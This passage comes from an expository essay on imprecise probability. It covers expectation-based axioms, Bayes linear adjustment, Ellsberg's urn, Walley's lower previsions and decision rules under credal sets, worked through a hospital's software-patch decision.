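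Whittle saw other advantages in starting from expectation. Kelly mentions one in the memorial tribute *Peter Whittle*: quantum probability then differs from ordinary probability only by a modification of the axioms. The choice of starting point matters more for sets of distributions than for single distributions, because two sets can give the same range of probabilities for every event but different ranges of expectations.

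### Knowing only some expectations

Suppose engineers expect a patch to cause one hour of downtime on average, and know nothing else except that downtime can't be negative. To find how likely it is to last 10 hours or more, imagine a ticket that pays 10 if the downtime X reaches 10 hours and nothing otherwise. The ticket never pays more than X. By positivity and linearity, its expectation, 10 × P(X ≥ 10), is then at most E(X) = 1, so the probability is at most 0.1. The general result is Markov's inequality: for a quantity X that is never negative and any a above 0,

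P(X ≥ a) ≤ E(X) / a.

The bound is sharp, meaning that no lower figure would be correct in every case. If downtime is 10 hours with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, its mean is 1 and the probability of at least 10 hours is exactly 0.1. If downtime is always one hour, that probability is 0. The mean alone is consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.1, but a second expectation, such as the variance, narrows the range. Variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. If the engineers estimate the variance at 4, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of exceeding the mean by a or more to var(X) / (var(X) + a²). Ten hours exceeds the mean by 9, so the upper bound falls to 4 / 85, or about 0.047.

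One expectation can be enough to settle the choice about the hospital's patch. Suppose the supplier has no count of successes and failures and reports only that applying its patches has been worth 5.6 on average, and the system accepts this figure for the new patch. If h is the probability of harm, the probability that the patch works must be 0.56 + 5h. That leaves 0.44 − 6h for "no effect", which can't be negative, so h is at most about 0.073. Testing is worth 2.92 + 31h, which is between 2.92 and 5.19 and therefore always less than 5.6. The system should apply the patch, even though the probability of harm could be anywhere from zero to about one in fourteen. The price of 0.8 for "works" in the previous section did not settle this choice.

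*Expectation and statistical inference* calls an expectation "undecided" when the stated expectations only confine it to an interval. If the interval is too wide to be useful, Rougier advises refining the stated expectations or adding more. He thinks the linear programmes needed to find these intervals are so large that statisticians are forced to use full probability models, which hide how little they can really judge.

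### Bayes linear adjustment

Michael Goldstein's Bayes linear statistics, which he first published in 1981, avoids those large programmes. It asks only for means, variances and covariances. The covariance of X and D is the expectation of (X − E(X))(D − E(D)), and it is positive if the two tend to be high together. Once the agent observes D, it estimates X by the straight-line formula in D that has the smallest expected squared error. Astfalck, Bird and Williamson (2024), in *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference*, give the equations for any number of quantities. For one of each, they are:

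adjusted mean = E(X) + (cov(X, D) / var(D)) × (D − E(D))

adjusted variance = var(X) − cov(X, D)² / var(D)

Let X be the minutes of downtime a patch will cause on the hospital's real network, and D the minutes it causes on the test copy. The system starts with a mean of 50 and a variance of 16 for X, a mean of 20 and a variance of 9 for D, and a covariance of 6 between them. The copy is then down for 26 minutes. The adjusted mean of X is 50 + (6 / 9) × (26 − 20) = 54, and its adjusted variance is 16 − 6² / 9 = 12.

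The 6 / 9 comes from minimising the expected squared error. Suppose the system moves its estimate by H minutes for every minute by which the test result differs from 20. Its expected squared error is then 16 − 12H + 9H², which is smallest at H = 6 / 9, or 2/3, where it equals 12. The adjusted variance is therefore the expected squared error of the best linear estimate. It doesn't depend on the test result, so it would still be 12 if the copy were down for 80 minutes, even though a result 20 standard deviations above the mean would be a reason to doubt the system's inputs.

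The linear estimate sometimes agrees exactly with full conditioning. If D only records whether some event happened, any estimate based on D is linear, because a straight line can pass through any two points. In the first section, learning that the patch has some effect raised the probability that it works from 0.86 to about 0.935, and the linear formula gives the same result. Astfalck and colleagues prove that the two agree whenever the conditional mean is linear in the data, which covers many standard models besides the Gaussian one. For example, the formula (r + 1) / (n + 2) for the chance of another head is linear in r.

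Their theorem extends the agreement to variances, but in general the variances agree only on average. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After two flips, the adjusted variance of the bias is 1/24, or about 0.042, however the coin lands. The conditional variance is 0.05 after one head and 0.0375 after zero or two heads.

In other cases, the linear estimate misses what the data show. Suppose a device's setting is equally likely to be too low, correct or too high, coded as −1, 0 and 1, and the device crashes unless the setting is correct. The setting determines whether the device crashes, but the covariance between the two is zero. The linear estimate of the probability of a crash therefore stays at 2/3 whatever setting the system reads, while conditioning would move it to 0 or 1. The system could fix this by treating the square of the setting as a second piece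 of data, but only if it already suspected a curved relationship.

*Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment* calls the linear rule a generalisation of Bayes' theorem, not an approximation to it. That seems fair for an agent that has stated only means, variances and covariances, since it has no full distribution to approximate. An agent that does have a full distribution discards information by using the linear rule.

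### What a bounded agent gains and loses

For the 30 yes-or-no questions in the previous section, a bounded agent using Bayes linear methods needs 495 numbers instead of more than a billion: 30 means, 30 variances and 435 covariances. It can update them with ordinary matrix arithmetic. Astfalck and colleagues found their version of the method much quicker to compute than the simulation-based methods they compared it with.

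The agent can also check quickly that its variances and covariances form a valid covariance matrix, but this doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to each of three events and 0.125 to each pair happening together. The matrix passes the check, but the probability that at least one event happens would have to be at least 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125, which is impossible.

An adjusted mean can fall outside the range of possible values even when the inputs seem reasonable. In an example from Astfalck and colleagues, two quantities that can't be negative both start with a mean of 1. After two observations, their adjusted means are 1.68 and −1.17. An agent that used −1.17 as a price would accept a sure loss, because it would pay someone 1.17 to take over a gamble that can never lose money.

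Astfalck and colleagues move the estimates to the nearest permitted point, using a distance based on the adjusted variances and covariances. The second mean becomes 0, and the first rises to 2.02 because the two quantities tend to rise together. They also reduce the variances, with the second falling from 0.423 to 0.0154, on the grounds that an estimate far outside the permitted range is strong evidence that the true value is near the edge of that range. This is reasonable if the stated beliefs are sound and only the straight-line restriction caused the impossible estimate, but if the beliefs themselves are wrong, such an estimate is a reason for more doubt. The agent may not be able to tell which is the case, and they admit that even experienced practitioners would struggle to revise their covariances meaningfully.

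### Calibration and elicitation

Neither Whittle's axioms nor Goldstein's method guarantees that stated expectations will match results, but Whittle's sampling interpretation suggests comparing them with averages over many cases. Bayes linear analysts can also find bad inputs with inequalities such as Chebyshev's. With an adjusted variance of 12, the chance that actual downtime differs from the estimate by 12 minutes or more is at most 12 / 144, about 8 percent. If misses that large occur in 20 percent of a long run of similar patches, some of the stated means, variances or covariances are wrong. However, the test is weak because the bound holds for every distribution with that variance, so badly chosen inputs can easily pass.

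Squared-error penalties can be used to elicit expectations as they are for de Finetti's previsions, with the same limits. Covariances need more care. If an expert reports expectations of 50 for X, 20 for D and 1,006 for their product, the system would calculate a covariance of 1,006 − 50 × 20 = 6. But a 1 percent error in the expectation of the product would be about 10, which is larger than the covariance. It is safer to ask directly for the expectation of (X − 50)(D − 20), which is 6.

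## From Ellsberg's urn to Walley's lower previsions, 1961 to 1991

De Finetti and Whittle gave each gamble a single expectation, even if an agent had worked out only a few of these expectations. In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described some bets on which many people behave as if they had no single expectation. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each winning bet pays 1.

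| Bet on | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not red | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people choose red over blue in the first pair of bets, and the same people often choose "not red" over "not blue" in the second. Both times they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. No probability distribution fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to blue requires r > b, but preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires b + y > r + y, so b > r.

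In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly, although he found the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". Leonard Savage was among the people who made these choices, which violate his own axioms for expected utility.

The choices make sense for an agent that has a highest buying price for each bet and doesn't have to sell at the same price. The urn may contain anywhere from 0 to 60 blue balls, so a cautious agent would pay up to 1/3 for the bet on red, nothing for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". If it takes whichever bet has the higher buying price, it makes both common choices. These prices are not additive. The agent pays nothing for blue and nothing for yellow, but 2/3 for a bet that wins on either, because 60 balls are known to be blue or yellow.

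According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments suggest that this pattern of choices is rarer than people used to think. It also reports an alternative explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who argue that people suspect anyone offering a bet of having an advantage. An agent with a single distribution could make the same choices if it had that suspicion. Ellsberg's urn shows that a consistent attitude can exist without a single distribution behind it, but it is weaker evidence of how common that attitude is.

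### From Smith to Walley

The idea that some probabilities have no exact value is older than Ellsberg's urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. The British statistician C. A. B. Smith turned this idea into a theory of betting in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits Smith with questioning de Finetti's assumption that someone who won't buy a bet at a given price must be happy to sell it at that price. In Smith's alternative, as Vicig and Seidenfeld describe it, the agent names two probabilities for an event. It bets on the event at any price below the lower one, bets against it at any price above the upper one, and may decline to bet at prices in between.

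In 1975, Peter Williams extended this scheme from events to gambles in general, and to bets that can be called off. He also proved that consistent prices of this kind are always the lowest expectations over some set of distributions. His report was not published until 2007, but de Finetti read it in the 1970s. Williams later recalled that de Finetti thought it too close to "formal logic".

From 1974, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that an agent may decline to state an exact probability because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one. He represented such an agent's beliefs by a convex set of distributions, which he called a credal set. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

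Peter Walley brought this work together in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The basic notion is the lower prevision of a gamble f, written L(f), which is the highest price the agent is committed to paying for f. The upper prevision, U(f), is the lowest price at which the agent is committed to selling f. Strictly, the agent will pay any price below L(f). Miranda points out in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the theory leaves open whether it would pay exactly L(f).

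Selling f for a price μ has the same effect as buying −f for −μ, so

U(f) = −L(−f).

A full list of lower previsions therefore also contains the upper ones. On the evidence about the patch, the hospital's system would pay up to 0.70 for a ticket on "works". It would pay up to 0.02 for a ticket on "harm" and would sell that ticket for 0.20 or more. If L(f) and U(f) are equal, their common value is de Finetti's prevision.

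### Sure loss and coherence

De Finetti's previsions are coherent if they avoid sure loss, but lower previsions must meet a further condition. Miranda illustrates this condition with a contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black.

The contestant will pay up to €5,000 for the first prize and €4,000 for the second, and will sell the second for €6,000 or more. No combination of these trades loses money whatever he draws, but his prices still don't fit together:

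| Change in wealth (€) | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first prize for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

He accepts the first deal, and the second is at least as good whatever he draws, so he should sell the second prize for €5,000. His demand for €6,000 is therefore incoherent.

An agent avoids sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ that it has priced, with repetitions allowed,

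max over ω of Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Each term is the agent's gain from buying a gamble at its highest price, so the condition means that no combination of purchases loses money in every state. Coherence also takes account of any single priced gamble f₀ and any whole number m from 0 upwards:

max over ω of { Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − m[f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

With m = 0, this is the condition for avoiding sure loss. If the condition fails for some larger m, buying m units of f₀ at its stated price yields more in every state, by some margin, than a package the agent already accepts. The agent should therefore be willing to pay slightly more for f₀, so its stated price is too low.

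The test is simpler if the agent has priced a linear space of gambles, meaning that it has also priced every sum and every multiple of the gambles on its list. The prices are then coherent exactly when they satisfy three axioms:

1. L(f) ≥ min f. The agent will pay at least the smallest possible payoff.
2. L(λf) = λL(f) for every λ > 0. Twice the gamble is worth twice the price.
3. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). Two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate prices.

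The third axiom is called superadditivity. De Finetti and Whittle required equality instead of an inequality, which is the main mathematical difference between their theories and Walley's. The inequality allows for gambles that offset one another, as bets on blue and yellow do in Ellsberg's urn.

Miranda notes that Walley himself thought coherence in this sense too weak to capture everything that rational reasoning requires.

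### Credal sets and desirable gambles

An agent's prices determine a credal set, the set of all distributions under which each priced gamble f has an expectation of at least L(f). If the prices allow a sure loss, the set is empty. If they are coherent, each L(f) is the smallest expectation of f over the set.

Smallest expectations satisfy the axioms for simple reasons. An average can't be below the smallest payoff, and doubling a gamble doubles its expectation under every distribution. The smallest expectation of f + g is at least the sum of the smallest expectations of f and g, because f and g can each have a different worst distribution, while f + g must be evaluated under a single one. Proving the converse, that all coherent prices are smallest expectations, requires a theorem about separating convex sets, similar to the one behind de Finetti's result.

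For the patch, the credal set is a four-sided region in the space of distributions. An expectation is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its minimum and maximum over the region at corners.

| Works, no effect, harm | Expectation of applying | Expectation of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0, 0.02 | 8.8 | 5.78 |
| 0.80, 0, 0.20 | −2 | 3.8 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | −3 | 3.1 |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 6 | 3.82 |

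Applying the patch is therefore worth between −3 and 8.8, and testing it between 3.1 and 5.78. If the system had no evidence, its belief state would be vacuous, containing every distribution. Each action's value would then range from its worst payoff to its best, from −50 to 10 for applying the patch and from −5 to 6 for testing it.

Adding averages to a set of distributions does not change these prices, because an average cannot have a lower expectation than every distribution that went into it. Convexity is therefore harmless for buying and selling, but it is harder to defend as a claim about belief. Levi argued that an agent torn between two distributions should keep all their weighted averages as possible resolutions of the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds his reasons unclear and notes that averages can destroy independence. Suppose one expert thinks each of two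 patches works with probability 0.9, another says 0.5, and both regard the patches as independent. If the two distributions are averaged equally, each patch works with probability 0.7 and both work with probability 0.53. Independence would require 0.49, so under the average one patch's success is evidence about the other, which neither expert believes.

The third way to represent the same beliefs is to list the gambles the agent would accept in exchange for nothing. These are its desirable gambles. Wheeler gives four rules for them, based on the work of Williams and Walley:

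1. Reject any gamble that can lose and can never gain.
2. Accept any gamble that can never lose.
3. If a gamble is acceptable, so is any positive multiple of it.
4. If two gambles are acceptable, so is their sum.

The last three rules let an agent derive the consequences of a few judgements. The agent gets prices from desirable gambles by finding the highest μ for which f − μ is desirable. It gets desirable gambles from a credal set by accepting any gamble whose expectation is at least 0 under every distribution in the set. The hospital's system finds testing desirable because the expectation of testing is never below 3.1. It doesn't find applying desirable, nor the opposite gamble, −f, whose expectation could be as low as −8.8, so its beliefs don't determine whether applying is better or worse than waiting.

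The three representations differ only in borderline cases. A free ticket on blue in Ellsberg's urn has a lower prevision of 0, the same as having no ticket. Yet the ticket can win and can't lose, so a sensible agent would want it. A list of desirable gambles can include the ticket and leave out the gamble that always pays 0, but a lower prevision can't distinguish them. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives this as one reason for preferring desirable gambles, or partial preference orderings, as the basis of a general theory. The other is that lower previsions may not settle what an agent should believe after an event whose lower probability was 0. Quaeghebeur's 2026 course still lists credal sets, desirability and interval expectations among its topics.

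### Natural extension in the patch example

The hospital's system priced only tickets on "works" and "harm", but it has to decide about applying and testing. Natural extension derives the least committal coherent prices for new gambles from the prices already set. It plays the same role for lower previsions as de Finetti's fundamental theorem does for exact ones.

Let w, n and h be the probabilities that the patch works, has no effect and does harm. The lower prevision of applying is the solution of a linear programme:

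minimise 10w − 50h, subject to w ≥ 0.7, 0.02 ≤ h ≤ 0.20, n ≥ 0 and w + n + h = 1.

The expectation falls as w falls and as h rises, so it is lowest when w is at its smallest allowed value, 0.7, and h is at its largest, 0.20. These leave 0.1 for n, which is also allowed, so the minimum is 7 − 10 = −3.

The system can reach the same figure without mentioning distributions. It buys 10 tickets on "works" at 0.70 each and bets 50 units against "harm" by selling 50 tickets on it at 0.20 each. Its stated prices already commit it to both trades. If it also makes a fixed payment of 3, it has reproduced the gamble of applying the patch:

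| | Works | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10 tickets on "works" at 0.70 | 3 | −7 | −7 |
| Sell 50 tickets on "harm" at 0.20 | 10 | 10 | −40 |
| Fixed payment | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Total, the same as applying | 10 | 0 | −50 |

Applying is therefore equivalent to a package of acceptable bets minus 3, and the system must value it at −3 or more. The distribution (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) shows that its evidence doesn't justify any higher price. The two calculations always agree on a finite set of states, provided the stated prices avoid sure loss. Miranda gives the general formula for the betting version:

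E(f) = max over λᵢ ≥ 0 of min over ω of { f(ω) − Σ λᵢ[gᵢ(ω) − L(gᵢ)] }.

Here the gᵢ are the gambles already priced, λᵢ is the number of units bought of each, and E is the natural extension. Selling a ticket counts as buying its negative. The other limits are derived the same way. The price of 3.1 for testing follows from 7 tickets on "works" and 4 against "harm". The upper price of 8.8 for applying follows from the system buying 60 tickets on "harm" at 0.02 each.

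Engineers can also use the numbers of tickets to work out which evidence would help most. Raising the lower bound on "works" by one percentage point would raise the lowest value of applying the patch by 0.1, while cutting the upper bound on "harm" by one point would raise it by 0.5. Engineers who want to justify applying the patch at once should therefore look first for evidence about harm.

Natural extension can correct incoherent prices, provided they avoid sure loss. For example, it would lower the contestant's selling price for the second prize from €6,000 to €5,000. If the prices allow a sure loss, the formula gives every gamble an infinite value, much as every statement in logic follows from a contradiction. Wheeler notes that natural extension in fact contains classical propositional logic as a special case. An agent should check for sure loss before it relies on any extended price.

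### Why expectations have to come first

An agent with a single distribution can start from either probabilities or expectations without losing information, but the choice can matter when it uses lower and upper values. Suppose an agent facing three states judges only that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2. The corners of its credal set are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Across this set, the probabilities of states 1 and 3 each range from 0 to 1, and that of state 2 ranges from 0 to 0.5. Bounds on pairs of states add no information, because the probability of a pair is 1 minus that of the remaining state.

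If the agent records only these bounds on events, it also admits the distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5), which makes state 2 more likely than state 1. This changes the lower expectation of some gambles. A gamble that pays 1 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3 has an expectation equal to the probability of state 1 minus that of state 2. The minimum expectation is 0 under the original judgement but −0.5 under the event bounds. No other event bounds would do better, because tighter ones would exclude distributions that the agent considers possible and looser ones would admit more that it has ruled out.

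If each state stands for a ticket that pays 1 when it occurs, the judgement is L(state 1 − state 2) ≥ 0. Similarly, "A is at least c times as likely as B" becomes L(A − cB) ≥ 0. Such comparisons are often easier to make than numerical estimates. If the hospital's engineers add that the patch is at least ten times as likely to work as to do harm, the lowest expectation of applying it rises from −3 to 3.5, at w = 0.70 and h = 0.07. If the system converted its credal set to event bounds before calculating, it would keep only the bounds w ≥ 0.70 and h ≤ 1/11. The lowest expectation would then be about 2.45, almost a third lower.

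Walley gives a similar example with a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements imply that the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. A gamble that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a draw has a lower expectation of 0 under the original judgements, but −1/6 if only these bounds are kept. The information lost by keeping only the bounds also affects probabilities conditional on the home team not losing.

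Wheeler describes two credal sets for how a tossed soup can will land that have identical lower and upper probabilities for every event but give different selling prices for the same gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the can lands on its side and −1 if it lands upside down, and its upper prevision is 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other. An agent that stored only the lower and upper probabilities of events could not tell which price was right. For this reason Walley's theory starts from gambles and treats lower probabilities as the special case where the gamble pays 1 or 0.

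### The cost of finding the prices

The linear programme for natural extension, like the programmes for de Finetti's theorem, has an unknown for every state, and each new yes-or-no event can double the number of states. The betting version has an unknown for each stated price instead, but the agent still has to check the total payoff in every state. Checking lower and upper prices for coherence is no easier than checking exact prices, because exact prices are a special case.

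Storing the beliefs can also take a lot of memory. With ten states, a single distribution takes nine numbers, while a full list of lower probabilities takes 1,022, one for each event that is neither impossible nor certain. A credal set may take even more, because it can have any number of corners.

An agent can often avoid much of this work by merging states that give the same payoff for every gamble involved. Twenty patches with three possible outcomes each have about 3.5 billion combinations of outcomes. If the agent's only judgements are separate bounds for each patch, it needs just three states to evaluate a gamble on one patch. Merging helps less when the agent judges that patches are linked, for example that two are likely to fail together.

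A bounded agent can also stop the calculation early, but when it is setting a buying price it should search for bets rather than distributions. Any package of acceptable bets that never pays more than the gamble gives a safe buying price. If the system considered only the 50 tickets against "harm", it would conclude that applying was worth at least −10, which is too cautious but can't lead it to overpay. If it instead searched through distributions and stopped after (0.80, 0, 0.20), it would put the lowest value at −2, which is higher than its evidence supports.

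The Choquet integral is a well-known formula that computes a lower expectation directly from the lower probabilities of events. It is reliable only if those probabilities are "2-monotone", meaning that L(A or B) + L(A and B) is at least L(A) + L(B) for every pair of events, where L is the lower probability. Walley's counterexample uses two coin tosses. Each is fair, but nothing is known about whether the first affects the second. The expected number of heads is exactly 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. But the formula adds the lower probability of at least one head, which is 1/2 because the tosses may always match, to the lower probability of two heads, which is 0 because they may always differ. This gives a lower expectation of 1/2, and the corresponding upper expectation is 3/2. In Walley's experience, most lower probabilities in applications are not 2-monotone, so an agent that relied on the formula would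 often get needlessly wide bounds.

### Belief or incomplete elicitation

De Finetti and Savage took an interval to describe incomplete knowledge of an exact opinion. Many readers attribute a similar view to the statistician I. J. Good, who compared the mind to a black box. On this reading, the box contains an exact distribution, but its owner can get only rough comparisons out of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Good meant this literally, since he may have regarded the distribution as only a calculating device.

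Levi and Walley insisted on distinguishing two cases, which Miranda calls incompleteness and indeterminacy. Beliefs are incomplete if the agent has not managed to work out or report an exact value, perhaps because it lacks computing power. They are indeterminate if the agent neither prefers one of two bets nor regards them as equally good, perhaps because its information is scarce or conflicting.

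Both cases lead to the same credal set and the same prices, so natural extension can't show which one applies. Ellsberg's urn distinguishes them because, as the philosopher Katie Steele has pointed out, an agent with a hidden exact distribution who chooses by expected utility would never make both of the common choices. Someone who thinks those choices are reasonable therefore has to accept that a set of distributions can describe belief itself. De Finetti's supporters can instead hold that the choices are mistaken, or adopt Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation.

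Indecision also differs from indifference when one option improves slightly. An agent that regards applying and testing as equal should choose applying if the payoff of applying rises by 0.1 in every state. Under the credal set for the patch, the expectation of applying minus that of testing ranges from −6.1 to 3.02. With the improvement it ranges from −6.0 to 3.12, which still includes zero, so the system remains undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements to argue against the claim that indecision and indifference always lead to the same behaviour.

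The two cases call for different remedies in a computer system. More computing time will narrow the system's bounds if they are wide because it stopped a calculation early, but it will not show how many balls in the urn are blue. The hospital's system could have both problems at once, and its operators would want to know which was making the bounds wide before they paid for more computing or another test.

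### Are sharp ends any better than sharp numbers?

De Finetti and Savage also asked how an agent that can't name one exact probability could be expected to name two. If 0.86 is too precise for "works", 0.70 seems too precise as well. The objection doesn't apply to Ellsberg's urn, because its limits of 0 and 2/3 come from counting the balls. The limits for the patch come from records and engineers' opinions, and somebody had to choose them.

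Walley's reply rests on his view, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most models capture only some of an agent's dispositions to bet. On this view, a lower prevision of 0.70 means that the agent will buy the bet at any price below 0.70, but not that it would refuse to pay 0.71. The end of the interval marks the limit of the agent's stated commitments, and the agent's attitude may not change sharply there.

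This also makes rounding safer. If the system is unsure about its bounds, it can widen them to "at least 0.65" for "works" and "at most 0.22" for "harm". The lowest value of applying drops from −3 to −4.5, so the system gives up some information, but everything it still asserts follows from what it asserted before. An exact price can't be rounded safely in either direction, because it commits the agent to both buying and selling. Vicig and Seidenfeld add that an interval is appropriate when eliciting an exact probability is unreliable or too expensive, and that the interval's width gives a first measure of the imprecision.

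These replies work less well when a choice depends on the end of an interval. Suppose testing were impossible and the system compared applying the patch with waiting by their lowest expectations. If the probability that the patch works were at least 0.70, the system would apply it only if the upper bound on the probability of harm were below 0.14. It would apply the patch with an upper bound of 0.13 and wait with one of 0.15, although the hospital's records might give no reason to choose one bound over the other.

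## Rules for choosing under a set of probabilities, 1974 to 2026

Comparing the lowest expectations of applying and waiting is only one way to choose under a credal set. The action with the highest expectation may differ between distributions in the set, so the agent needs a decision rule to determine which actions it may take. All the rules below select the action with the highest expectation if the set contains only one distribution, but they can give different results for larger sets.

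E_p(a) denotes the expectation of action a under distribution p. The regret of a under p is the best action's expectation under p minus E_p(a).

| Rule | The agent may choose action a if |
|---|---|
| Maximin | no other action has a higher lowest expectation |
| Minimax regret | no other action has a smaller largest regret |
| E-admissibility | there is a p in the set such that, for every alternative b, E_p(a) ≥ E_p(b) |
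| Maximality | for every alternative b, there is a p in the set such that E_p(a) ≥ E_p(b) |
| Interval dominance | for every alternative b, the highest expectation of a is at least the lowest expectation of b |

The definitions of E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "some distribution" and "every alternative". An action is E-admissible if there is some distribution in the set under which it is at least as good as every alternative. It is maximal if for every alternative there is some distribution in the set under which it is at least as good, so the distribution can differ from one alternative to the next.

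Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he points out that strict Bayesians and those who allow indeterminate probabilities both require an acceptable action to maximise expected utility under some distribution. Walley seems to endorse maximality, according to Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

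### The patch example under each rule

| Action | Lowest expectation | Highest expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now | −3 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Test on a copy | 3.1 | 5.78 | 3.02 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |

Maximin selects testing because its lowest expectation is the highest of the options. Minimax regret also selects testing, whose largest regret is 3.02, compared with 6.1 for applying. Testing reaches that regret under the distribution (0.98, 0, 0.02), where applying is worth 3.02 more, and applying reaches its own under (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), where testing is worth 6.1 more.

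The other three rules permit both applying and testing. Applying is best under (0.98, 0, 0.02), and testing is best under (0.80, 0, 0.20). All three rules exclude waiting, because testing is worth at least 3.1 under every distribution. The system then needs another way to choose between applying and testing. As Schervish and colleagues explain, Levi's full theory has later stages for this purpose, one of which compares the security of the E-admissible actions. If the system measures security by the lowest expectation, it will test.

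Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that once the agent has discarded actions that another action matches or beats in every state, every E-admissible action is maximal and every maximal action passes interval dominance. A maximin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. Troffaes compares the rules on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. A plain bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expectation ranges from 1.12 to 2.80. A riskier bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so its expectation ranges from about 0.93 to 2.78. Interval dominance keeps both bets because these ranges overlap. Maximality drops the riskier bet because the plain bet's expectation is higher by at least 0.02 under every distribution.

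For n actions, checking interval dominance takes 2n linear programmes, while checking maximality takes n² − n. With a hundred actions, that is 200 against 9,900. An agent with limited computing power can therefore use interval dominance to discard the clearly inferior actions, then apply a stricter rule to the rest.

Under minimax regret, adding an action can change the choice between the others even if the new action isn't chosen. Suppose the supplier also offers an experimental version of the patch, which works or does harm in the same cases as the ordinary one but is worth 17 if it works and −200 if it does harm. Under (0.98, 0, 0.02) its expected value is 12.66, so the largest regret for testing rises to 6.88. The largest regret for applying the ordinary patch stays at 6.1, so the system now applies that patch untested. Maximin still selects testing, because a new action doesn't change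 the lowest expectations of the old ones. E-admissibility and maximality would permit the experimental version, since it is best under one of the distributions in the set.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximin from conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent chooses between acts, which give a result in each state, and it can mix two acts by letting a chance device with known odds decide which of them it gets. The axioms are:

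1. Weak order: the agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
2. Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
3. Monotonicity: if the result of f is at least as good as that of g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
4. Certainty-independence: f is better than g exactly when a mixture of f with a constant act is better than the same mixture of g with that constant act.
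5. Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. Non-degeneracy: the agent prefers some act to some other.

An agent satisfies all six axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Its preferences determine that set uniquely.

Ellsberg's urn shows why certainty-independence covers only mixtures with constant acts. To a maximin agent, a ticket on blue and a ticket on yellow are each worth 0. If a fair coin decides which ticket the agent gets, the agent wins with probability 1/3 however many of the 60 balls are blue. So a mixture of yellow and blue is worth 1/3, while a mixture of blue with itself is still worth 0. The independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory rules this out because it requires two equally good acts to stay equally good when each is mixed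 with the same third act. A constant act can't offset the risk in another act, so restricting the axiom to constant acts lets the agent value hedging.

Maximin implies the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment, whereas E-admissibility permits both those choices and the opposite ones. But the theorem doesn't show that an uncertain agent ought to use maximin. Its first axiom assumes that the agent can rank all its options, which Levi and Walley denied. The set of distributions in the theorem also comes from the agent's choices rather than its evidence, so a wide set may reflect a cautious temperament as much as a lack of information.

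### A coin or a die

In 2026, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, whose own theory of belief includes credal sets as a special case, proposed a bet that separates maximality from E-admissibility. An agent knows that a coin's probability of heads differs from 50% by more than 5 percentage points, but not in which direction or by how much. It can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair 20-sided die showing 12 or more, which has probability 0.45. A winning bet pays 1.

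Whatever probability the agent gives to heads, either heads or tails has a probability of at least 0.5. Under each distribution, at least one coin bet is therefore better than the die, so the die is not E-admissible. But neither coin bet is better than the die under every distribution, because either one wins with a probability below 0.45 if the coin favours the other side strongly enough. Maximality therefore permits all three bets. Maximin selects the die, because the probability of winning either coin bet could be as low as 0. Minimax regret also selects the die, whose largest regret is 0.55, compared with 1 for each coin bet.

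Schervish and colleagues had already used a similar example, in which the options are a certain payoff of 0.4 and two mirror-image bets on an event whose probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximin selects the certain payoff, though it doesn't have the highest expected value under any distribution in the set.

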